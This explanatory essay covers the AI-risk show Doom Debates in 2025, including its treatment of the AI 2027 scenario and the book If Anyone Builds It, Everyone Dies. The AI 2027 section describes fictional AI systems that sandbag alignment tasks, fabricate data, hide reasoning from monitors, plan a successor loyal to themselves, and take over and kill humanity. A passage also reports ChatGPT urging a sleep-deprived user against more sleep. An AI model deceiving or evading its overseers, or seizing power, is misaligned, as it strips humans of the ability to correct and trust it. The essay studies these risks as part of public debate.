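# Doom Debates in 2025: AI 2027 and the Yudkowsky–Soares book

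## What is Doom Debates, and how did it grow in 2025?

Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast about the risk that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, started it in June 2024 and hosts it. He asks guests for their P(Doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and then asks why it isn't higher. During 2025 he explained the AI 2027 scenario to his viewers, held a launch party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and hired a full-time producer. ("2025" means the calendar year throughout. The show's first anniversary fell in June, so the year covers the end of a one-man hobby and the start of a donor-funded production.)

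### Shapira and his reasons

Shapira studied computer science and runs Relationship Hero, a company that sells dating and relationship coaching. His interest in AI risk is much older than the show. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, he recalled discovering Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2007, when he was 20 and Yudkowsky was still writing one a day. Yudkowsky is the writer who did most to spread the idea that an AI far smarter than people would probably kill them. In 2009 Shapira visited him once a week for about eight weeks to sit beside him and keep him working. Shapira still assumed for years that the danger was decades away, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

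Shapira (2026) described what he did next in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to online video makers. He joined PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants a treaty to pause frontier AI development, and led chants at its protests. In 2023 he debated self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, in live audio rooms on Twitter. One opponent was George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving car company. Yudkowsky had debated Hotz a couple of weeks earlier, and some listeners told Shapira that he had done better than Yudkowsky. The talk show *Dr. Phil* and the YouTube channel Jubilee also invited Shapira to speak for the "doomers", the people who think AI catastrophe is likely.

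Shapira said that listening to other people's shows finally pushed him to start his own. Prominent guests such as the investor Marc Andreessen would dismiss AI risk with what he considered weak arguments, the host would nod along, and Shapira had no platform from which to answer. He told this story in hindsight to aspiring broadcasters, and it is perhaps a little neat, but it fits the show's early catalogue. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) lists an attack on Steven Pinker's case for AI optimism and a reply to the investor Martin Casado alongside the first debates.

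### How the show works

Episodes come out once or twice a week in three main formats. In a debate, Shapira argues with a guest. In an interview, he mostly helps a guest he agrees with to explain a position. In a reaction episode, which has no guest, he plays or reads someone else's talk, interview or article and comments on it. Debates and interviews overlap, since he has to probe a position before he can attack it. Viewers have complimented him on his interviewing, which surprised him.

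Shapira's preparation varies a lot by guest. Before the economics writer Noah Smith came on, Shapira listened to thousands of words of Smith's blog posts and built an outline of quotations to put to him. For the streamer Destiny, he needed little more than his standard list of claims, because he planned to walk Destiny through the argument for AI doom and see where Destiny objected. The 2024 debate with the economist Robin Hanson was more elaborate. The episode list shows two preparation episodes, including one in which Shapira argued *against* AI doom, and a separate analysis afterwards.

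The standard list is what Shapira calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a claim on the way to catastrophe, and a guest "gets off" at the first one they reject. The claims run roughly in this order:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, is coming soon.
2. AI can go far beyond human intelligence.
3. Such an AI could do physical harm, even if it starts out as software.
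4. Greater intelligence does not bring moral goodness with it.
5. AI companies have no development process that would keep it safe.
6. Its capabilities will rise too fast for people to manage.
7. It will seek power and resources on a vast scale.
8. Alignment, the problem of making its goals match what humans intend, is too hard to solve in the time available.
9. Solving alignment would not by itself bring peace, because people would still fight over what the AI should do.
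10. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would not spare humanity.

The format helps a host locate a disagreement quickly and stops a guest from sliding between objections. It also shows how many claims the conclusion depends on. A guest with a mild doubt at every stop can reasonably end up with a low P(Doom) without ever getting off the train, and the metaphor doesn't fit that guest well. Someone who gave each of the ten claims 90% would end up at only 35% if the claims were independent and all necessary. That multiplication is a poor guide to anyone's real estimate, because claim 9 matters only if claim 8 is false and several of the others tend to be true or false together.

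Shapira's own P(Doom) is about 50% and has barely changed. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview that the podcaster Theo Jaffee recorded in December 2023, he put it at 50% by 2040 and added that "10 to 90" would do as well. He gave the same figure and date on The Bayesian Conspiracy. In the February 2026 talk he said about 50% over roughly twenty years, which moves the end date to the mid-2040s, though he expects humans to lose control of AI in fewer than ten years.

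Shapira told Jaffee that the range is wide because it reflects several incompatible pictures of the future, such as governments coordinating to stop AI or companies accelerating as hard as they can. Anyone who has to make a decision must still combine these into one number. When critics say he made the number up, he replies that 0.01% would strike most people as obviously too low, so some rough figure above it has to be defensible. That is a fair argument against tiny estimates, but a much weaker one for choosing 50% over 10%. Shapira more or less concedes this, since he told Jaffee he was happy to leave people at 10%. He accepts Yudkowsky's core argument and says his own number is lower to allow for everything he might have misunderstood.

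The show aims to raise awareness of extinction risk from AI and to improve the quality of debate about it. The second aim came later. Shapira first imagined a video version of his Twitter arguments, with almost anyone who turned up. After debating Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin and Keith Duggar of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he decided that well-known opponents were no better at debating than he was, and began to aim for people like OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He will consider the show a success when such people can no longer comfortably ignore an invitation. In early 2026, about one invitation in ten succeeded, Altman had not replied, and Shapira put the show at about one percent of where it needs to be.

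### Audience, staff and money

The show had about 2,500 subscribers in January 2025. In July it advertised 30,000 watch hours, which must be a running total, because the show reported fewer hours than that per month a year later. In February 2026 Shapira spoke of about 2,000 watch hours per video, which works out to roughly 8,000 to 17,000 hours a month at one or two videos a week. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, a fundraising appeal with figures from August 2026, Shapira claimed over 20,000 watch hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month. These are all the show's own numbers, but they are consistent with one another and indicate a small channel growing quickly. Shapira estimated that the Dwarkesh Podcast, a leading interview show about AI, had about 25 times as much watching and listening.

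The subscriber count in the transcript of the February 2026 talk does not fit the channel's other figures. The transcript puts it at 150,000 on YouTube, sixty times the count thirteen months earlier. In the same talk, Shapira said advertising brought in $400 a month. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, said in the forum discussion of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) that two of his videos had earned roughly four and seven dollars per thousand views. At those rates, $400 corresponds to between 57,000 and 100,000 views a month, or less than one view per subscriber. The 2,000 watch hours would average 48 seconds per subscriber.

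Paid promotion could produce a channel like that, since people who subscribe after seeing an ad may never come back. Shapira lists YouTube ads among the marketing that donations help pay for, but he gives no amount or dates. A simpler explanation is that the transcript has an extra zero. Later in the talk, he said that a show with an audience 25 or 50 times his could support itself through advertising, then suggested that half a million would be enough for someone on YouTube. This implies that his own following was 10,000 to 20,000. The August 2026 appeal gives no subscriber count, so the 150,000 figure remains unconfirmed, and watch hours are a better measure of growth.

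The money is easier to follow. For the first year Shapira worked alone and unpaid, living on his company and his savings. Then a viewer gave one bitcoin. Shapira took this as a reason to "get serious about production": he hired Ori Nagel as full-time producer and paid contractors to build a studio. Nagel had known him for almost twenty years and had spent one of them on communications for ControlAI, a campaign group. (Nagel's P(Doom) is about 75%, which makes Shapira the optimist on the team.)

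Advertising and ten-dollar subscriptions could not cover these costs, so the show turned to large gifts. It ran a donation drive in September 2025 and gave "mission partner" status to anyone who donated $1,000 or more. By February 2026, 25 viewers had donated. By August, 70 had given a total of more than $200,000, including $150,000 from a single viewer. The next two gifts were $20,000 and $15,000; another 18 people gave between $1,000 and $5,000, and 49 gave $500 or less. These gifts total between about $203,000 and $300,000, so the largest donor supplied at least half of the money and probably close to three-quarters. That person is very likely the bitcoin donor, since a bitcoin sold for more than $100,000 in the summer of 2025 and no other gift comes near that amount.

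Production costs $150,000 a year, with $120,000 going to Nagel's salary and the rest to interns and other outside help. The largest gift therefore covers a full year at this level. Shapira has taken no income from the show and has promised to take none through 2027. YouTube advertising brings in about $5,000 a year. The August 2026 appeal was for another $50,000 to keep the same pace through the end of the year, and in September Shapira reported that one donor, Daniel Brockman, had given that amount. The show depends on a few rich viewers to continue in its current form, but Shapira wrote that if the money ran out, he would carry on alone with fewer and rougher episodes.

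### Other people's shows

In 2025 Shapira also co-presented *Warning Shots*, the AI Risk Network's weekly recap of AI risk news, with John Sherman, who hosts the podcast For Humanity, and Michael Zafiris, who runs the channel Lethal Intelligence. The AI Risk Network dated the eleventh episode 28 September 2025, so the programme would have started in mid-July if it never missed a week. That episode discussed a $100 billion partnership between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The programme appears on the Doom Debates channel and its partners' channels, which gives Shapira a regular news slot that doesn't require a guest. He has said that Sherman's shows are the only others that tell viewers plainly that P(Doom) is high.

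The exchange with The Bayesian Conspiracy was a single long conversation. It was more searching because the hosts, Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, come from the same rationalist community as Shapira and share much of his worry. Brodski asked whether spreading that worry does any good, since he had seen people become seriously depressed after accepting the case for doom. Shapira was willing to call his work fearmongering because he thought the public was not afraid enough, given the size of the danger. He compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. In this case, the fever would be public pressure to regulate AI companies. He also thought the early audience was misleading, because a message of doom first attracts people who are looking for one.

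Then he asked whether Brodski would snap his fingers if that would give 95% of the world's population a 95% P(Doom), for the right reasons. "Honestly, I might not," said Brodski, unless people could hold the belief and still live normal lives. Zuber worried that most people have nothing useful to do with the knowledge. Shapira replied that humans have always lived with the certainty of their own deaths. That answers Brodski's concern better than Zuber's doubt about whether awareness leads to anything, which a show devoted to awareness needs to address.

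### What does a dollar buy?

In September 2025 two people tried to put numbers on this kind of work. Austin Chen belongs to Manifund, a charity platform that funds AI safety videos and also handles donations to Doom Debates. Marcus Abramovitch is one of its regrantors, people who decide where some of its money goes. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed ranking channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" (QAVM) per dollar:

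QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share of the video watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Qa is the quality of the audience, set at 1 for a random person in the world and higher for influential or well-placed viewers. Qf is the fidelity of the message relative to an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. If two minutes of a channel are worth one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.5. Qm ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Where creators sent no data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. Costs include the creator's time at a market rate, minus any revenue. Good channels scored 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar.

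Doom Debates came third from bottom on the list, with a Qf of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution. A commenter, Michael Dickens, recalculated the list in three other ways, and Doom Debates came last of ten channels each time. On plain views per dollar, it scored about 1, compared with 36 for AI in Context, the video channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Much of this depends on the decision to count unpaid work as a cost. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and podcasts, complained that Abramovitch had counted about three times as many weeks of his work as his grant had covered. Abramovitch argued that unpaid creators will eventually want pay, that they could spend the time on something else, and that a channel could otherwise improve its score just by not paying its staff. He acknowledged that the rule hit Doom Debates "quite severely". The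 rule is right as a measure of everything that goes into a video, but for a donor deciding where to send money, it matters that Shapira works for free and will continue to for a stated period.

Shapira objected instead that the method compares one project's first year with another's first ten, and that Nvidia would have scored poorly at the start. Chen agreed that growth was a key reason to back such a show, and Dickens thought most of its expected value came from the chance that it would take off. Abramovitch had already declined to count future growth, because every creator would claim to expect it.

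As a rough check, the later figures of over 20,000 watch hours and a $12,500 budget per month work out to about 96 viewer-minutes per dollar, without adjusting for quality or counting Shapira's time. Including his time at $100,000 a year, the rate Abramovitch used for Spartz, lowers the result to about 58. Both results are higher than the 8 viewer-minutes per dollar that Abramovitch estimated for paying to promote YouTube videos. Neither is evidence of the hoped-for explosive growth, at least so far.

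Several commenters doubted that minutes were the right thing to count. One, lilly, compared the measure to counting bednets handed out instead of cases of malaria prevented. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform the public about such risks, pointed out that surveys can come closer to measuring the real goal. His group had surveyed people before and after they saw its media work, and reported that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view.

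In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) wanted to count the actions viewers take. His example was a Siliconversations video that did little except urge viewers to email their political representatives. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%, while a far more polished video with 1.4 million views produced many fewer. Doom Debates would probably score low on that measure too. When one of the video makers asked Shapira in February 2026 what he wanted his audience to do, he said he didn't know which action would make the most difference, but that sharing the show was among the most efficient.

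## What did the show make of AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, had predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after that post, and he left in a public split in mid-2024. Another author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wrote the scenario because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but nobody had worked through what one would look like.

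### How the scenario works

The story runs on a feedback loop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains its AIs above all to speed up AI research, so each system helps to build the next one sooner. In mid-2025 its world has AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, and they bungle simple errands. Coding agents already save their users hours or days. From there the systems improve quickly:

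| System | Date in the story | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Codes well, fails at long tasks | 1.5x |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3x |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4x |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50x |

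The step from Agent-2 to Agent-3 looks oddly small. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but gets only a fourfold gain in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods as opposed to more chips. Coding is just one part of research, and experiments still have to wait for chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms, so it estimates that the fourfold gain roughly doubles the overall pace. The big jump comes when Agent-4 also becomes better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

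Meanwhile, the systems' goals drift away from what OpenBrain intended. The company writes a document of rules and principles and trains each model to follow it, but most of the training rewards success at hard tasks. OpenBrain can check honesty only in narrow technical areas, and elsewhere a model that merely seems honest scores as well as one that is. Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data. It does so less often after honesty training, but OpenBrain can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. AI 2027 describes Agent-4, with an apology for the anthropomorphism, as coming to like success and AI progress and to treat the rules as a nuisance, much as a chief executive might treat regulations.

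Two developments make this hard to correct. Since March 2027 the models have reasoned in strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer read their thoughts. In February Chinese spies stole Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, leaving China's leading company only about two months behind. OpenBrain then relies on Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

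OpenBrain catches Agent-4 after Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and in October 2027 a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### One vote, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the government and helps run a vast build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty. They replace themselves with a joint successor that serves their own goals. By mid-2030 humans are in its way, and it kills them with biological weapons.

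In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and questions them separately until their lies contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. The switch slows progress, since Safer-1 speeds up research 20x and Agent-4 had reached 70x. The government keeps OpenBrain competitive by giving it most of its American rivals' computing power. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but researchers can now see what is wrong, and its successor is aligned.

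The good ending needs a lot of luck as well as the right vote, though the identical margins make a single vote look decisive. Lifland agreed with his AXRP interviewer that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should expect. He and his coauthors had tried to write a version with a longer and safer slowdown, but gave up because they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

### Shapira's episode

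Twelve days after the scenario was published, Shapira (2025) went through it year by year in an episode also titled *AI 2027*. He called it "highly plausible" and said he liked it so much that he had given it a whole episode. About 23 of the first 54 minutes went to the events of 2027, four to the race ending and five to the slowdown. The episode was a sympathetic explanation of the scenario, with neither its authors nor a critic there to debate the numbers.

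"Highly plausible" fairly describes the scenario's general shape but overstates the likelihood of its details. Lifland told AXRP that the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific kind of goal they assigned to the AIs. In his show notes, Shapira pointed viewers to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts, and the episode's title credited the scenario to a "top superforecaster". A good record is a stronger reason to take a forecast seriously than to believe in a particular year.

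Shapira was more cautious about dates when he spoke to The Bayesian Conspiracy in July. He thought the 2027 forecast was "roughly in the right ballpark" and claimed no better insight than the AI companies or the forecasting site Metaculus. His own most likely range for AGI was one to 15 years, "maybe 20 or 30", which includes 2027 but doesn't particularly favour it.

Shapira also described a faster catastrophe than the one in AI 2027. He still thought the most likely form of doom was what Yudkowsky calls FOOM, an abrupt explosion of self-improvement. Even if the whole process took longer, he expected big parts of an AI's plan to be under way within days or hours, because so many computers are easy to hijack. In the scenario, by contrast, Agent-4 never tries to escape its datacentre, and the AIs wait years before killing anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that an AI in Agent-4's position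 would probably have more to lose from being noticed than to gain from escaping. An explosion lasting days might come without warning, leaving no time for the leaked memo or the vote that occur in the scenario.

### Was the timeline model any good?

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous titotal (2025), was the main published attack on AI 2027. It dealt only with the forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. As titotal explained, the term meant an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

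One of the central disputes was about time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks them. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, growth is exponential. AI 2027 also gave substantial weight, 45% in the original model, to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

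A made-up example shows how this assumption can make a model predict AGI soon almost regardless of what AI can do today. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time. Then *n* doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. Going from four-hour tasks to 4,000-hour tasks, about two years of full-time work, needs ten doublings and takes 39 months. Starting from 15 milliseconds instead would require about 20 more doublings but add only about 18 months. With ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes six months, those extra doublings would add ten years.

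When shown a comparison between starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours, Lifland said the model's behaviour was probably wrong, because he would have thought such rapid growth much less likely from the lower starting point. He accepted that anyone confident that growth was not superexponential should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely. He and Kokotajlo promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, and argued that a flawed model was still worth publishing because it let others see and criticise their reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly welcomed the critique but argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

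The dispute over the timeline model mattered less to the scenario than it might seem. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had finished the timeline forecast late, and that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The forecast mainly explained their reasoning, and the 2027 date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. So titotal's objections don't refute the scenario, but the model supports it less than a reader of the technical appendices would assume.

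### Testing short timelines

In November 2025, Shapira debated timelines with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Benson-Tilsen shares Shapira's fear that AGI could cause human extinction, but expects it to arrive much later than Shapira does.

On the Doom Train, Benson-Tilsen would therefore get off at the first stop, the claim that AGI is coming soon. That is odd, because Benson-Tilsen expects catastrophe if AGI is built. The first claim affects how urgent the problem is, but the danger depends on the later ones. Shapira also reasons this way. He had told The Bayesian Conspiracy that his P(Doom) would rise to about 75% if he were certain that AIs better than people at steering events were coming. If ten years passed with little progress, he would push back his date for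 AGI but still expect doom once it arrived. He said his view would start to break down if such AIs existed and no catastrophe followed.

That test may come too late to be of much use, so Shapira's nearer forecasts deserve attention. In 2023 he had heard from friends, and read in the news, that companies were replacing staff with chatbots. He predicted that US unemployment would rise from about 4% to at least 6% by the middle of 2025, but it stayed about where it was. This was his clearest near-term forecast, and he brought up the miss himself. He said he would not update but would double down and extend the deadline by two years. He allowed that it might take three, four or five, though one or two felt more likely.

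Shapira deserves credit for admitting the error, but the extension did little to address it. He had inferred that jobs would disappear because chatbots could do them, and he gave no reason why that inference would work better the second time. *AI 2027* is more careful. In its scenario for October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, partly because AI has created other jobs. Shapira's failed prediction is therefore little evidence against the scenario, though it does suggest that he expected AI to affect the economy sooner than *AI 2027* does.

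### How the forecasts changed

The title *AI 2027* overstated its authors' confidence in that year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo had already moved his median later before publication. Shapira said in July that the forecast had moved to 2028 or 2029, but part of that apparent change was a gap between the title and the medians that had existed from the start.

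For a while the evidence favoured a later date. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%.

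Their forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the dates only slightly but conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could produce vastly different predictions. The three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

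Forecasts shortened sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

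Their main evidence was a METR study of the AI company Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

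The estimate is very uncertain. 凤凰网 reported that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. At the low end, AI's contribution would be close to zero. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report left out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The index also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, which choosing a good research question lacks. Still, several simpler extrapolations in the update, using different data, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

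All this supports the prediction in *AI 2027* that seemed most extravagant to many readers in 2025, that AI would soon speed up AI research substantially. It also makes Shapira's "right ballpark" judgment look better than it did in February, and a much later date like Benson-Tilsen's look worse. It doesn't support the 2025 timeline model, because the new forecast rests on different evidence. Nor does a faster pace of research show that an AI's goals will drift as Agent-4's do, that its makers will fail to correct them, or that it will wait until 2030 to act. Shapira has kept using the scenario for what it supports best, its claim about timelines. In June 2026 he still cited it as the reference on that subject in *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (2026), a series of short debates with conference-goers. His extended unemployment forecast runs to mid-2027, a few months before the fictional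 committee votes on Agent-4.

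## What did the show do for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* told a story with dates, while the book's argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Shapira promoted the book heavily on the show. He urged viewers to buy it, interviewed Yudkowsky, hosted a launch party and kept returning to the subject into November. Most of this was advocacy, with some debate.

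### The argument of the book

It has four steps:

1. Companies grow AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the system does well at its tasks, and nobody chooses, or can read off afterwards, what goals those numbers contain.
2. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the goals that the makers intended.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would have a reason to displace humanity, and the ability to do it.
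4. Countries must therefore agree to stop everyone from building one.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution for the second step. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on more of their genes, but it produced people who want good food and sex for their own sake and who invented contraception. The third step doesn't require the AI to be malicious. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

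The fourth step needs more support than the first three provide. Someone could accept the first three and still hope that researchers will solve alignment in time, or that early AIs will help. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is far too hard for present methods and that nobody will get a second attempt. This is claim 8 on the Doom Train, and much of the disagreement about the book is about it.

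The book was a New York Times bestseller by 25 September, when Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed it on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a Harvard Law School event notice, adds that the New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the best books of 2025, and that speakers had cited it in the US Congress and the House of Lords.

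### "Just buy the damn thing"

Days before publication, in *Get ready for LAUNCH WEEK!!!*, Shapira asked viewers who had got something out of the show to buy the book in return, at $14.99 on Kindle. He wanted them to buy it that week and persuade friends, family and colleagues to do the same, because the New York Times would be "checking".

Shapira openly campaigned to sell the book. He also called it a contribution to high-quality discourse, which is the show's second aim, but he was asking people to buy it before they could read it.

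### The Yudkowsky interview

The interview came out on 15 September on Shapira's personal YouTube channel. He posted the transcript, *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* (2025), to LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The two talked for almost two and a half hours, including about 40 minutes on Yudkowsky's general advice about clear thinking. Shapira called him the most important thinker of our time and barely challenged the book's main claims, and Yudkowsky made most of the corrections.

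The most telling exchange was about Shapira's own summary of the case for doom, which gave two reasons: intelligence can go far above the human level, and the world's infrastructure isn't secure. Yudkowsky replied that Shapira had left out the part where superintelligences end up wanting to hurt people by default and this is hard to prevent. "I consider that fairly prominent," he said. Without that part, the argument establishes only that a superintelligence could win a fight against humans. Shapira admitted the omission, which was odd because he invented the Doom Train, and it has separate stops for an AI's morals, its pursuit of power and the difficulty of alignment.

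Shapira also asked what the "it" in the title meant. Yudkowsky said he meant an AI that can plan in the real world and develop its own technology from scratch, or one that can build a smarter AI to do so, not GPT-4. People who ask why chatbots haven't killed anyone are therefore asking about the wrong systems. He acknowledged that chatbots had surprised him, because he would have expected AI to master coding before conversation.

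Shapira compared AI to a pile of uranium approaching a chain reaction to explain how it could be harmless for years and then suddenly not. Yudkowsky added that an extra 0.65% of the neutrons separates a reactor that warms up gradually from one that explodes. But he would not agree that AI was clearly heading for such a threshold. He said that if he believed that, he would be much surer that everyone would be dead in two years. He was unsure whether more of the same would be enough or whether some piece was still missing.

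This definition makes the book's thesis hard to test until it is too late, and Shapira's test of his own view has the same problem. One LessWrong commenter complained that current AIs are far easier to align than anyone imagined in the 2000s, and that Yudkowsky gave this no weight. He did give weight to bad behaviour, describing a stranger who was sleeping four hours a night while talking to ChatGPT and who sent him a screenshot of ChatGPT arguing against more sleep. That is a fair answer to people who infer from friendly chatbots that AI is aligned by default, but it would be stronger if Yudkowsky had also said what good behaviour would have made him less worried.

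Yudkowsky was more persuasive about why AI can't simply be set to work on alignment. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the problem within four years, but both its leaders later resigned and the team no longer exists. As Shapira summarised it, the company's idea was to have a weak AGI help align the next one, and so on. Yudkowsky objected that training an AI to do good work means rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and people can't reliably tell which alignment ideas are good. They can't try the AI's plan and penalise it if it fails, because by then everyone would be dead. OpenBrain has the same difficulty in *AI 2027* but gets past it in the slowdown ending, so *AI 2027* evidently treats the problem as less absolute than Yudkowsky does.

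### What a treaty would involve

Yudkowsky also described how the international agreement might work. A few major nuclear powers would have to forbid everyone, including themselves, from doing the dangerous things. Leaders who shared all his beliefs would allow no more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Less certain leaders could at least build an off switch by putting the chips in monitored data centres, where they could permit some work and stop it all if necessary.

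Shapira asked about an exception for narrow AI, such as Google DeepMind's systems for predicting the structure of proteins. Yudkowsky was cautious because training on a narrow problem doesn't guarantee a narrow AI; general intelligence may be the easiest way to solve it. He pointed out that human brains evolved for chipping flint and arguing politics, and ended up building nuclear reactors. He thought that he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano might be able to check whether such a project was safe, but he wouldn't trust Sam Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to do so. Governments would then have to decide whose judgment to trust, and he would find it perfectly reasonable for them to refuse any exception.

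The treaty also has to deal with countries that ignore it. Yudkowsky's example was North Korea collecting 100,000 GPUs. He said the other powers should warn North Korea clearly, then destroy the data centre with a conventional strike if it carried on, even though it has nuclear weapons. He argued that the policy is unworkable without an answer to rogue states. He is right that a ban without enforcement would be worth little, but attacking a nuclear-armed country risks a different catastrophe. A leader would need a lot of confidence in the first three steps of the book before accepting the fourth in this form. Shapira agreed and moved on, though a sceptical host would have stayed on this point much longer.

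Several LessWrong readers noticed how little disagreement there was in the interview. One complained of "fawning", and another found it "a bit too consensual" and wanted Shapira to argue the positions of other major figures in the field. A third defended the lavish introduction as normal for viewers who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Shapira replied that it probably bothered only a small part of his target audience. At the end of the recording, he promised to keep "shilling" the book in his other videos.

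### The launch party

The party was a livestream on publication day, planned for three hours, with the new producer Ori Nagel as co-host. According to the wiki page *Liron Shapira*, Astral Codex Ten had pointed its readers to it. Shapira had advertised ten guests, including his co-hosts from *Warning Shots*; Liv Boeree, a poker champion and science communicator; an OpenAI employee who goes by Roon; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist well known for doubting that AGI is near. The list doesn't show who attended, but Shapira later released separate recordings from the party with at least three people: Emmett Shear, Holly Elmore and Max Tegmark, who had not been on the list.

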